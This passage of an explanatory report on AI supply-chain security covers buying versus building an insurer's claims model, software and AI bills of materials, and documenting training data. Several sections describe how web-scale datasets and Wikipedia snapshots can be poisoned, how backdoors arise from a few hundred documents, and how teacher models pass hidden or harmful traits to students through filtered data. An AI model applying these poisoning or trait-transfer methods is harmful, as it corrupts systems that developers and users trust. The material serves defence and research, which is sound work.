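Supporters of buying argue that the provider is more skilled at security than the insurer and has matching incentives. They conclude that the insurer should subscribe if the risk it hands over exceeds the new risk it takes on.

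Some evidence supports the claim about skill. Insurers in the EIOPA survey named a lack of skilled staff as one of their main obstacles. In *Unraveling the Impact of Cloud Adoption on Cybersecurity Risks in Healthcare*, Menon, Jung and Ngac (2024) found that cloud adoption was associated with fewer data breaches at hospitals in data from 2011 to 2017, though they call the findings preliminary. Cyentia Institute's *Cloud Risk Surface Report*, which covers 18,000 organisations, found that computers on a company's own premises were 13 times more likely to appear on blacklists than those at the top cloud providers.

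But these studies cover cloud computing in general, and a company that hosts models may be much younger and smaller than the top cloud providers. Suppliers can also be slow to fix basic faults. According to SOCRadar's summary of Verizon's 2026 data, third parties took almost eight months to resolve half of the weak-password and permission problems found in their cloud accounts. Only 23 percent had fully fixed problems with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

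A provider also faces more determined attackers, because a single break-in can expose many customers. Fireworks, the model host breached twice in October 2026, has more than 10,000 customers, and investigators attributed the first breach to a well-known criminal group, as Greig reports. Better defences may not offset this added threat, so the insurer has to assess the particular provider rather than rely on the average.

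A provider's incentives only partly match its customers'. A provider that loses customers' data can lose business, as the three that OpenRouter dropped did, but OpenRouter had not publicly named them by December 1, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*. OpenRouter notified its own customers who might have been affected, but an insurer that dealt directly with one of the three could not have learned from OpenRouter's announcement that its provider had a problem.

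US insurance rules also place the duty on the insurer. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings together state regulators, has issued a model bulletin on AI. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the bulletin holds insurers responsible for checking their data and model vendors but places no direct requirements on the vendors. Because smaller insurers may lack the market power to make vendors comply, the NAIC set up a task force to develop oversight of the vendors themselves. The first phase of the NAIC's draft *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026) covers pricing and underwriting (deciding whom to insure and on what terms), so it would not cover the vendor of this claims system.

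European insurers have more legal support. In the EIOPA survey, they cited the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which sets rules for financial companies' technology suppliers, as a way to manage their reliance on third parties. A law can require a provider to accept an audit, but the provider still won't bear all the losses if a claimant's medical report leaks.

The case for buying is weakest on risk. The insurer hands hosting, the original training and protection of the weights to the provider, but it still faces threats from crafted documents and excessive permissions. It also becomes exposed to breaches at the provider and unannounced changes to the model. According to Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026), third parties were involved in 48 percent of the breaches in Verizon's latest data, up from 30 percent a year earlier.

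That increase is a reason for caution, and Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) covers a large dataset of more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. But the increase doesn't show that buying is more dangerous, because the 48 percent is a share of all breaches, not a customer's chance of suffering one. The share would also rise if companies used more suppliers or if other kinds of breach became less common. An insurer that builds its own system has third parties too, including the hub and the makers of its software.

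### The argument that building is safer

Supporters of building the model in-house point out that claim files stay inside the company. They add that the insurer can inspect and change whatever it runs, and that nobody has a stronger reason than the insurer to protect the system.

Keeping the files in-house removes one route for leaks. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of language models that analyse computer logs, explains that an organisation that hosts its own model can restrict access to it and decide what to record. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) rates the leakage risk of its own self-hosted design as "minimal, nearly none", compared with moderate for a model reached through a provider's interface.

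That rating is a judgement about a design its creators were proposing, not a measured rate of leaks. It also assumes the insurer sets up the server properly. *LLM4Log* notes that self-hosting makes the operator responsible for securing the server, the retrieval system and all stored prompts and outputs. An insurer that neglects this work keeps its files away from the provider but may make them easier for others to reach, which would mean a higher *q* in the expected-loss calculation.

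Being able to inspect and change the system helps the insurer more with the classifier than with the downloaded model. The insurer can trace a suspicious label to the adjuster who entered it, correct it and retrain, but it can't do the same with the downloaded model's original training data. Inspecting even the classifier takes skilled staff, so the staff shortage that favours buying also limits what an insurer gains from control.

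The insurer's incentives are imperfect too. It has good reason to prevent manipulation because it pays every fraudulent claim the system approves. If someone steals medical reports, though, much of the harm falls on the claimants. Fines and lawsuits make the insurer pay for some of that harm, but it may still spend too little on protecting the files, for the same reason a provider might. The team that builds the system may also be under pressure to process claims faster.

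An insurer may choose an arrangement for reasons other than security. The law firm DLA Piper reports that insurers in the EIOPA survey tend to buy standard products for general needs, but prefer to develop their own applications on top of third-party or open-source models for core processes where they want a competitive advantage. Claims handling is a core process, so this preference could lead an insurer to the downloaded model, which has the highest expected loss in the illustrative calculation. The insurer would then need to budget for securing it. If better server security and fewer copies of the claims cut *q* from 3 percent to 1 percent, its expected loss would fall to $210,000, the same as the subscription's.

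## What a software bill of materials does, and how it has been extended to models

When somebody finds a flaw in a software component, an organisation has to check whether it uses that component, and if so, in which product and version. With a software bill of materials (SBOM), it can search a list instead of asking every team.

### From a published flaw to a patched product

Suppose Fabrikam's reporting program uses a library that produces PDF files, and that library uses another one, PixelPack, to compress images. Fabrikam's developers chose the PDF library but may never have heard of PixelPack.

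When they build the program, a tool lists its components, including PixelPack, with the producer, name and version of each. It also gives each one an identifier that other databases also use, because two producers can give different components the same name. A common kind, the package URL, combines the collection a component came from with the component's name and version, as in `pkg:pypi/pixelpack@2.3.1`.

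The tool also records a hash of each file. A tampered copy of PixelPack 2.3.1 can have the same identifier as the genuine one, but its hash will differ. The last part of the entry is the dependency links, which show that the program includes the PDF library and that the library includes PixelPack.

Later, a researcher discovers that a malicious image can make PixelPack run an attacker's code, and PixelPack's producer fixes this in version 2.3.2. A public database lists the flaw under PixelPack's identifier, along with the affected versions. Fabrikam searches all its SBOMs for that identifier and finds the reporting program. The dependency links show that the old PixelPack came with the program's PDF library, so Fabrikam needs an updated version of that library.

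A match doesn't always mean the program is at risk, since the PDF library might never use the faulty part of PixelPack. The program's producer can report this in a machine-readable format such as VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), and Fabrikam can then work on more urgent flaws. If the program is at risk, the producer can use the same kind of notice to tell customers that a fix is coming. After installing the fix, Fabrikam needs a new SBOM, because the old one still lists version 2.3.1.

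A company can't search its SBOMs for a flaw until somebody publishes it. After attackers released a malicious version of LiteLLM in early 2026, a company with SBOMs could have checked quickly whether it was running that version, but its credentials might already have been stolen.

An SBOM helps only if someone searches it. Allan Friedman, who led work on SBOMs in the US government, said in RedMonk's podcast *The BOM Explosion & Why PQC Stopped Being 10 Years Away* (2026) that companies that once sold only SBOM tools had all changed direction. They had realised that "the point is not to have the SBOM, it's to use the SBOM". A supply-chain security company that Friedman advises sponsored the podcast.

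### The 2026 minimum elements

The US government published a list of minimum elements for an SBOM in 2021. On July 29, 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner organisations replaced it with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which has 17 data fields, ten of them new.

| | Kept from 2021, some with changes | New in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
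| About the SBOM | Author, timestamp | Author's signature, version of the SBOM, name and version of the data format, name and version of the tool, generation context |
| About each component | Producer, name, version, identifiers, dependency relationship | Hash value, hash algorithm, licence |

The generation context shows whether the author made the SBOM from the source code or from the finished program. The two can contain different components. The signature shows who wrote the SBOM and that nobody has changed it since, but a signed SBOM can still be incomplete.

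In the new list, CISA also asks for all of a program's components. In 2021 an SBOM had to cover only top-level dependencies, the components that a program uses directly. If Fabrikam's reporting program has 12 of these, and they bring in another 140 components, its SBOM could have listed only those 12 and left out PixelPack. A customer should be able to conclude that a new flaw doesn't affect a product if its SBOM doesn't list the faulty component.

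If information is missing from an SBOM, its author should state whether it is unknown or withheld. The 2021 list didn't separate these cases, although they call for different responses. A buyer can ask a supplier to disclose what it has withheld, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement. If the supplier doesn't have the information, that suggests it doesn't keep track of what is in its own product. CISA says that buyers may treat an SBOM as incomplete if the author withholds essential data about a component.

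An SBOM may leave out files that aren't code, though it can include those that affect security, such as configuration files. This is sensible for ordinary software, where a help page or an icon rarely contains a flaw, but it could let a supplier list every library that runs a model and omit the model itself. The supplier could argue that a safetensors weights file isn't code, and could argue this even more easily about training data. CISA regards AI as software and applies the minimum elements to it, but adds no fields for models and defines the hash field in terms of "executable" files.

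### Online services

CISA also applies the minimum elements to online services, but acknowledges two difficulties. The producer and the customer share the work of securing a service, which may limit what the customer can do with an SBOM. Services also change so often that sending a new SBOM each time could overwhelm both sides. To avoid this, CISA suggests an interface from which customers can retrieve a snapshot of the current SBOM.

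An SBOM for an online service can help a customer find a vulnerable component but doesn't let the customer fix it, although CISA maintains that such an SBOM keeps all the usual benefits of transparency. If Fabrikam found PixelPack in the SBOM for its accounting assistant, it couldn't install the new version itself. It could ask the vendor when the fix would arrive, stop uploading images or disconnect the assistant. These are useful options, but Fabrikam would need the SBOM in time to use them.

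A list of software components can also miss the risk that matters most to a subscriber. Notion's customers needed to know that another company, Fireworks, was processing some of their chats, but an SBOM listing only the libraries in Notion's product would not have shown this.

### The European Union's legal duty

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU, is making SBOMs compulsory for many products. A manufacturer must draw up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format that covers at least the top-level dependencies, according to the online glossary entry *Software bill of materials (SBOM)*. This legal minimum covers fewer levels of dependencies than CISA's voluntary one. An SBOM for Fabrikam's reporting program could list the 12 direct dependencies, omit PixelPack and still comply.

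The manufacturer has to give the SBOM to market surveillance authorities on reasoned request, but doesn't have to publish it. Under the wording reproduced by Springlex (2024), the manufacturer decides whether users receive it. A buyer who wants the SBOM should ask for it in the contract.

The Act's reporting duties began on September 11, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). A German bill published by the Bundestag gives December 11, 2027, as the date when the Act applies in full, which includes the SBOM duty.

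Hosted models will often fall outside the Act. It covers remote processing only if the product needs that processing to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer developed the software or had it developed on its behalf. If Fabrikam's accounting vendor built its own server to run the assistant, the Act probably covers that server. It probably doesn't cover a general-purpose model that the vendor rents from another company, because it excludes cloud services developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. A separate EU directive sets security duties for cloud providers.

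### The G7's list for AI

For more detail on AI, CISA refers readers to the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*. The list supplements an ordinary SBOM and divides the additional information into seven clusters. The group had outlined the idea in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), hosted by BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, announced the finished list on May 13, 2026, in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026).

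| Cluster | Elements | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The list itself, including its author, version and signature |
| System-level properties | 9 | The whole system, including its components, data flows and intended use |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, origin, training and limitations |
| Dataset properties | 10 | The datasets used during a model's life |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware needed to run the system |
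| Security properties | 4 | Controls, certifications, security contacts and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Measures of security and of day-to-day operation |

The clusters contain 50 elements in total, although Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, put the number at 48.

Eight of the 13 model elements resemble those for any component: name, identifier, version, timestamp, producer, hash value, hash algorithm and licence. The other five are a description, the model's properties (such as its architecture and number of weights), its inputs and outputs, its training methods, and links to other documents. Those documents may include a model card, in which the developer describes the model's uses and limits.

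The G7's model producer element can have several entries, one for each company that trained or fine-tuned the model, while CISA allows only one producer per component. A full G7 entry for Composer 2, which Anysphere built on Moonshot's Kimi, would therefore name both companies.

The system-level cluster could also help with threat modelling because it covers the data flows between components, including the interfaces of any outside services. A threat modeller could use this information to draw much of a data flow diagram, and would see suppliers such as Fireworks.

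The list has no separate element for how much a system can decide or do without a person, which is a significant omission for agents. The working group recognised that such an element would help in judging the damage from a compromise, but left it out because countries may address autonomy in other ways, such as safety requirements.

The group describes the list's elements as "not mandatory" and open to revision. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) contrasts them with parallel duties under the EU AI Act, which will be binding once they take effect, and suggests that the list could help companies meet some of those duties.

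### An entry for a downloaded model and one for a subscribed model

The table shows shortened entries that Fabrikam might write for two invented models, one that it downloads to read salespeople's notes and one that it uses through a provider.

| Element | Downloaded model | Subscribed model |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Notes-8B | Chat-Large |
| Producer | Harrow Labs | Meridian AI |
| Version | 1.2 | 2026-09 |
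| Identifier | `pkg:huggingface/harrow-labs/notes-8b@4c1e…` | `chat-large-2026-09` (the provider's own name for it) |
| Hash algorithm | SHA-256 | Unknown |
| Hash value | `9f2c…e71a` | Unknown |
| Lineage | Fine-tuned from Harrow Base 8B | Unknown |
| Training methods | Link to the model card | Link to the provider's summary |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Provider's terms of service |

Fabrikam can hash the downloaded file, but it never receives the subscribed model's file. The G7 group recommends marking the hash as unknown in such cases. If Meridian wrote the entry, it could not honestly mark the hash as unknown, because it has the file. Under CISA's rule, Meridian would have to supply the hash or state that it was withholding it.

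Even if Meridian published a hash, Fabrikam couldn't check it against the model that answers its requests. But if the hash changed while the version name stayed the same, Fabrikam would know that the provider had replaced the model and could run its test questions again.

One hash may not be enough for the downloaded model. The G7 group gives the example of a hash of the weights, the model file or other related files. Fabrikam should also record a hash of the tokenizer.

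### Searching for a flawed model

If a researcher found a backdoor in Notes-8B, Fabrikam could search its lists for the model's identifier or hash and find the server that runs it. Fine-tuning or compressing the model produces a new file with a new hash, however, so a search for the original hash misses every modified version, and Fabrikam would need the lineage records to find those.

The G7 list puts lineage in the model description, along with capabilities and limitations. If an author writes the lineage as prose, a search tool has to extract the parent model's name from the text. Dependency links are easier to search, and the G7 definition of these links includes a component that is "largely derived" from another.

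CISA's definition of a dependency is narrower, because it requires that one component need the other to operate. An adapter can't run without its base model, so the base model belongs in the list. A fully fine-tuned model runs on its own, so its author could leave out the parent model. However, CISA advises authors to list copied code as a dependency, and an author could reasonably treat copied weights the same way.

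Flaws in models are also harder to publish. The notice about PixelPack could name the affected versions and the one that fixed the problem. CrowdStrike's finding about insecure code from DeepSeek-R1 fits that format less well, because there may be no repaired version. The G7 list has an element for links to databases of known vulnerabilities, but somebody still has to fill those databases. Fabrikam would also have to replace the model or restrict its use, which is more drastic than applying a patch.

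The G7 group accepts that its list "by itself is not sufficient for increasing cybersecurity along the supply chain" and recommends connecting it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. That connection already exists for software libraries, but for flaws in a model's behaviour, people would first have to agree on what an advisory should contain.

### How SPDX and CycloneDX record a model

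The G7 list specifies what to record but not how to write it in a file. Most SBOMs use either the SPDX format, developed under the Linux Foundation, or the CycloneDX format, introduced by OWASP. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how SPDX acquired its fields for AI. The CycloneDX column below follows *Minimum Elements*, a proposal for sbomqs, a tool that scores SBOMs.

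| | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|
| The model | An entry that uses the AI profile, a set of 20 fields of which 5 are required | A component of the type `machine-learning-model` |
| Details of the model | Individual fields, such as `typeOfModel`, `hyperparameter` and `limitation` | A `modelCard` section inside the component |
| A dataset | An entry that uses the Dataset profile | A component of the type `data` |
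| Common reasons to choose it | Licences, provenance and governance | Vulnerability management and automated security checks |

Either format could hold the entry for Notes-8B. A company that mainly wants to search for flaws may prefer CycloneDX, while one that has to account for licences and origins may prefer SPDX. CISA recommends that organisations accept any widely used format, so Fabrikam's software should be able to read both.

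More than 90 people helped choose the SPDX fields from 103 candidates. Rajbahadur and colleagues found that the chosen fields could represent 13 of the 14 kinds of information they took from the EU AI Act's registration rules, all except the parties involved in testing. This is good coverage, although people who had helped write the standard made the comparison. It shows only that the format has a place for the information, which the supplier still has to provide.

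In a trial at a large software company, the team could fill 40 percent of the fields for third-party models automatically, using web pages and interfaces such as Hugging Face's. Somebody has to find the remaining 60 percent by hand or mark it as unknown, and the model's developer may not have the information either. In interviews for the same project, an engineer said that their start-up usually gave documentation a low priority and suffered for it later.

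### Whether the G7 list sets a floor

Friedman and Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, argue that the G7 list can't serve as a baseline because the G7 group calls its elements optional, whereas the 2021 SBOM list set out what its authors considered necessary. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because CISA's 2026 elements create no new requirements either, and a contract or law can make a voluntary list binding.

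Friedman and Leiserson's stronger objection is that some elements are too vague. Under "security controls", one supplier could write "encryption and access controls" while another linked to a 40-page report. Both would have completed the element, but a buyer's software couldn't compare the answers. They also point out that the G7 agencies drew up the list without broad participation from the companies that would produce and use it.

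As a starting point for discussion, they propose a shorter list of nine fields for models: name, version, identifiers, an integrity reference such as a hash, licence, supplier, origin, lineage and supporting documents. Separating supplier from origin helps a buyer tell a downloaded copy from the original. For example, if a hub user compresses Notes-8B and uploads the result, that user is the supplier and Harrow Labs is the origin.

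Two routes to wider use of bills of materials for AI systems have been proposed. On the supply side, developers, customers, toolmakers and governments would agree on a minimum list that works in both SPDX and CycloneDX. On the demand side, governments and large buyers would start by requiring suppliers to know what is in their AI systems and to answer questions about it. The payment-card industry already requires companies to keep an inventory of the third-party components in their custom software, but doesn't prescribe a format.

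Each route has a weakness. Talks about a common list could take a long time if no customer is waiting for the result. If buyers demand AI bills of materials before a list is agreed, suppliers will have to prepare a different version for each buyer. If suppliers are only required to keep internal records, they avoid that problem, but customers have to trust them that the records exist and are adequate.

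Friedman and Leiserson therefore recommend pursuing both routes together, and offer sample wording for legislation. An official would have 540 days to finalise the minimum list, then 180 days to update the procurement rules so that contracts require it. Government buyers might wait almost two years for this requirement after such a law took effect. In the meantime, a simpler contract clause could require suppliers to keep an inventory good enough to show promptly whether a newly discovered flaw in a model like Notes-8B affects their products.

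## Can a bill of materials cover training data?

A flaw in Notes-8B could come from the data that Harrow Labs used to train it. If Fabrikam's list named that data, Fabrikam could search for a faulty dataset the way it searched for PixelPack, the faulty image library. Friedman and Leiserson quote CISA's 2023 proposal that SBOMs should cover AI models and their dependencies, "including data".

The proposal rests on an analogy. A list of software components is useful because five things are true of the components:

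1. People can identify them. "PixelPack 2.3.1" means the same thing to everyone who uses the name.
2. They stay fixed. PixelPack 2.3.1 will be the same file next year.
3. Researchers can publish their faults under that name, and users can look them up.
4. Engineers can trace a fault to its effect by checking whether a program uses the faulty code.
5. Users can replace the faulty part with a repaired one.

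If all five also hold for training data, a list of datasets should do for models what an SBOM does for programs. A list could still be useful if only some hold. For example, a company that can identify a bad dataset but can't undo its effects can at least stop using the model or have a person check its riskier decisions.

### What a dataset entry would contain

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group proposes ten elements for each dataset: name, description, content, identifier, hash, provenance, statistical properties, sensitivity, dependency relationship and licence. The description includes what the developer used the dataset for, such as pre-training, fine-tuning or evaluation. Provenance covers the sources, the collection method, the cleaning and labelling steps, the creator and, for synthetic data, the generation method. The dependency relationship lists the software used to build the dataset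 and any earlier dataset it largely derives from. No element records a version or date, although a model's entry has both.

Friedman and Leiserson separate the fields that suppliers could fill in today from those that need more work.

| Field | Assessment | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Workable | A dataset may have nicknames or shortened names |
| Version or date | Workable | A dataset that keeps changing may need a time stamp |
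| Hash or similar check | Workable | Very large or scattered collections are hard to hash |
| Supplier | Workable | Little, because software can record it automatically |
| Licence | Workable | Data licences vary more than software licences |
| Origin (the underlying sources) | Hard | Later users may not know it and can't easily verify it |
| Lineage (the parent datasets) | Hard | Each parent needs its own name, version and hash |
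| Country of origin | Hard | Many datasets combine sources from several countries |
| Processing history | Hard | There is no agreed vocabulary, and some steps may predate the current owner |

The workable fields identify a dataset as a package, but it is hard to fill in the fields that describe how its contents got there. That history matters more for data than for code, because an engineer who distrusts PixelPack can read its source code, but nobody can read a large training set. Knowing Machines, a research project on training data, calculated that a full-time worker would need 781 years to look at each image in the LAION-5B dataset for one second.

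Developers often lack the information needed to document training data, and this is a bigger obstacle than file formats. The 18 fields in SPDX's Dataset profile, six of them required, include ones for the collection process, preprocessing and how the owner updates the dataset. But when Rajbahadur and colleagues interviewed practitioners in 2022 and 2023, an executive at a healthcare software company called the tracing of algorithms and training sets "a general mystery across the industry".

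### LAION-5B

LAION-5B is an index of more than five billion web links to images, each with a caption. LAION, the non-profit that made it, never distributed the images, so anyone who wanted to train on them had to download them from the original websites.

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material. Thiel compared its images with databases of known abuse images, using exact hashes and perceptual hashes, which still match after small changes to a picture. Searches for similar images and automatic classifiers produced further candidates, which outside organisations verified. LAION (2024) puts the total at 1,008 links, or 0.000017 percent of the dataset. LAION withdrew the dataset on the day it learned of the report's detailed findings and urged users to delete or clean their copies.

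Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had illegal images "unless you took some extraordinary measures to stop it", so the dataset's name alone was enough for a useful warning. A company with an AI bill of materials could have searched it for "LAION-5B" that afternoon. Without such lists, the public knew of a few users, such as the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. Knowing Machines could only guess that "perhaps hundreds" of other commercial models had trained on it.

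A match on the name would still have left open which images a model was trained on. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, said it had filtered the LAION data before training, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). A VEX notice can settle the equivalent question for software, but for a dataset the answer is in the processing history, which is one of the hard fields.

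Cleaning the dataset went better than might be expected, given that it is an index of images hosted on websites all over the world. LAION already had hashes for most of the images and compared them with about 16 million hashes from child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada, and with more from Thiel. It found 2,236 matching links without opening any of them. That figure is an upper limit because many of the links were probably dead.

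In August 2024 LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B with 5.5 billion pairs. Someone with an older copy, or a smaller dataset made from it, can compare the two and delete whatever is missing from the new version, much like applying a software patch. LAION also removed tens of millions of other entries, so the comparison doesn't reveal which entries linked to illegal images of abuse.

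The models were harder to deal with. In Fortune (2023), Thiel advised people with derived datasets to delete them or have them cleaned, but wanted platforms to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion. That version stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, the company Runway removed it the day before LAION announced the cleaned dataset. Runway described the removal as a planned retirement of unmaintained models. Thiel praised LAION's work and asked for the remaining "tainted models" to be withdrawn.

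A second case shows why a list should also connect models to their data. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection examined NudeNet, a set of more than 700,000 images for training nudity detectors, and found nearly 680 that it knew or suspected were abusive or harmful material involving minors. The dataset had been available for download since June 2019. The centre's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* describes a review of 50 academic projects, in which 13 had used the dataset and 29 had used a classifier trained on it. A search for the dataset would miss projects that list only the classifier, unless the classifier's entry names its training data.

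Both cases depended on an unusual resource, the hashes of known images that child-protection organisations had spent years collecting. An attacker who poisons a dataset can write new text each time, so its hash will not be in any existing collection. Reporting was also less orderly than it usually is for software. LAION learned of the findings from journalists one day before publication and complained that the researchers had not warned it first. A supplier field in the bill of materials would at least show researchers whom to contact.

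### Datasets that change after publication

LAION had most of its hashes because of an earlier study of a different threat. When a dataset consists of links, its contents depend on who controls the linked websites. An attacker can buy an expired domain name and put a new image at the old address. The index doesn't change, but everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the attacker's image with the original caption.

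In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues examined ten such datasets and found that an attacker could often control 0.01 percent of the images for $60 a year or less. That is about 40,000 images in LAION-400M, a smaller relative of LAION-5B. The team simulated an attack by poisoning 1,000 images, or 0.00025 percent, in its own copy of LAION-400M. A model trained on that copy misclassified a chosen image 60 percent of the time.

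The team bought some expired domains and logged the requests to see whether anyone still downloaded these datasets. It counted more than 800 downloads that it could have poisoned, but returned only error messages. It found no sign that a real attacker had done this before.

The G7's example for the dataset hash element is a hash "over the dataset file". For a dataset like LAION-5B, the natural file to hash is the index of links, which stays the same when the images behind the links change. LAION had published hashes of the links and captions, but these did not protect the images. To stop the attack, the maintainer has to publish a hash of each image, and the download program has to reject any image that doesn't match. At 32 bytes each, 5.8 billion hashes take up about 186 gigabytes, a small amount compared with the several hundred terabytes of images.

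Six of the datasets adopted the team's recommendation, and the most popular download program added an option to check the hashes. Three large datasets released after the paper's first version still had no hashes.

Checking each item against its hash can discard a lot of usable data. Researchers compared a 2018 copy of a dataset of 3.3 million images with what the same links returned in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize or re-encode images for harmless reasons, and a strict check discards these along with any poisoned ones. Perceptual hashes would keep more of the harmless images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the original's perceptual hash.

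A hash also doesn't help if the attacker acts before the maintainer computes it. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots that many developers use for training. The program that makes them visits articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can insert false text just before it reaches an article. Even if editors remove the text within minutes, it stays in the snapshot, and the snapshot still matches its hash. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5 percent of English articles if nothing else interfered, though limits on editing would probably prevent an attack of that size. They suggest holding each snapshot for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before releasing it.

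The store of documents used for retrieval is meant to change. Suppose Fabrikam's store holds 10,000 documents and staff edit 50 of them a day. A hash of the whole collection would be out of date within a day. Fabrikam could instead record a hash for each document, which takes about 320 kilobytes in total, and save each day's changes. If it also logs which documents were used for each answer, it can find every answer that used a malicious document.

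Friedman and Leiserson would include retrieval data in a bill of materials but concede that the document can't fully capture a changing system's state at a particular moment. For retrieval, Fabrikam needs a running log, which the bill of materials can reference. Retrieval data is harder to document than a software library but about as easy to replace. Once Fabrikam deletes a bad document from the store, the search index and any cache, the assistant can no longer retrieve it.

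### Data generated by another model

Developers often train models on text written by other models. This text can look harmless even when the model that wrote it was faulty, and there may be no outside attacker or false item to find.

Cloud, Le and colleagues described an example in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After filtering out any reference to the trait, they fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the remaining data. According to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), the student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Teachers trained to behave harmfully also passed on that behaviour through numbers.

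Gisler and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens with ordinary prose. They told each teacher, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals. A second model rejected paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a filter removed words connected with the animal. Students of the teacher told to love dolphins named dolphins 19 points more often than students of a neutral teacher did. The effect was 11 points for eagles, 2 or 3 for wolves and elephants, and not statistically significant for owls. When the teacher paraphrased insults about dolphins, the students' preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points.

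Later work has confirmed the effect, but its strength varies between models. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, reproduced it in Qwen2.5-7B and extended it to preferences for politicians. After training on the output of a teacher model with a preference for Donald Trump, Qwen named Trump in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent after training on neutral data. Google's Gemma showed a smaller effect, and the European model Ministral almost none.

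The team also trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers generated by models with a preference for pandas from neutral ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, so a buyer who ran that test on the dataset would have found almost nothing unusual. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports the effect in eight more kinds of task, again with large variations. When the task was summarising, the student almost always picked up a preference for whales but never one for giraffes.

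Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on a particular method of fine-tuning. LoRA builds an adapter from two narrow matrices, *A* and *B*, and adds it to the original weights *W*<sub>0</sub>, so that the model uses

*W* = *W*<sub>0</sub> + (α/*r*)*BA*.

The rank *r* determines how much the adapter can express, and α scales its influence. In the Qwen experiments, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the team trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. In one test, a student model named wolves in 50.4 percent of answers with the instructions used in training and in 12.9 percent without them. The model's original rate was 8.9 percent.

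These results make subliminal learning look like an unreliable way for traits to spread, at least in the open models tested. It is unclear whether they apply to the GPT-4.1 models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Many companies also use LoRA because it is cheap. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) offers some reassurance about longer chains of models. It follows seven traits through repeated rounds of training and finds that they usually fade or hold steady.

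Even a modest risk of this kind justifies a lineage entry, which takes the developer one line to write. If a teacher model turns out to be faulty, users can search for the datasets it generated, whereas inspecting the numbers would reveal little. Gisler and colleagues also suggest tracking provenance and testing the teacher directly. The entry should name the base models of both teacher and student, because most of the evidence concerns pairs that share a base model.

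The need for this information goes beyond subliminal learning. In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic showed that training data that passes safety screening can still make a model misaligned, meaning it behaves in ways its developers did not intend.

### Tracing a fault to particular data

A program either uses PixelPack's faulty code or it doesn't, but a model's behaviour can depend on particular training examples to different degrees. Data attribution methods try to measure how much it depends on them.

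The most direct method is to retrain without the example and compare the results. Let *M*(*D*) be the model trained on dataset *D*, and let *B* measure some behaviour, such as the share of frauds the model approves. The effect of example *e* is

effect(*e*) = *B*(*M*(*D*)) − *B*(*M*(*D* − {*e*})).

Fabrikam would need 10,000 extra training runs to measure this for each of 10,000 examples. Influence functions, a common shortcut, estimate the effect from a single trained model:

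effect(*e*) ≈ −(1/*n*) ∇*B* · *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇*L*(*e*).

Here *n* is the number of examples, ∇*L*(*e*) describes how the error on *e* changes as the weights change, and ∇*B* describes the same for the behaviour. *H* describes how the average error curves around the trained weights. It has one entry for every pair of weights, or about 1.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> entries for a model with 13 billion weights, so researchers have to approximate it for large models. The formula assumes that training ended at a point where no small change to the weights would reduce the error, which is rarely true of large models.

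Attribution scores can still help an investigator decide which examples to read first, but they are weaker as proof of cause, particularly for poisoning. If 250 documents together create a backdoor, removing any one of them could have almost no effect. Clarke and colleagues found in November 2026 that clean data can strengthen diluted poison, so the fault may also lie in a combination of datasets.

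Computing these scores requires both the model's weights and its training data. Fabrikam has both for its own fraud model but would have to ask Harrow Labs about Notes-8B. If a warning about a dataset includes the backdoor's trigger, though, Fabrikam can skip attribution and try the trigger on the model.

### Removing what a model has learned

Deleting a bad example from a dataset doesn't change a model that has already trained on it. In a simple form of training, each example moves the weights a small step:

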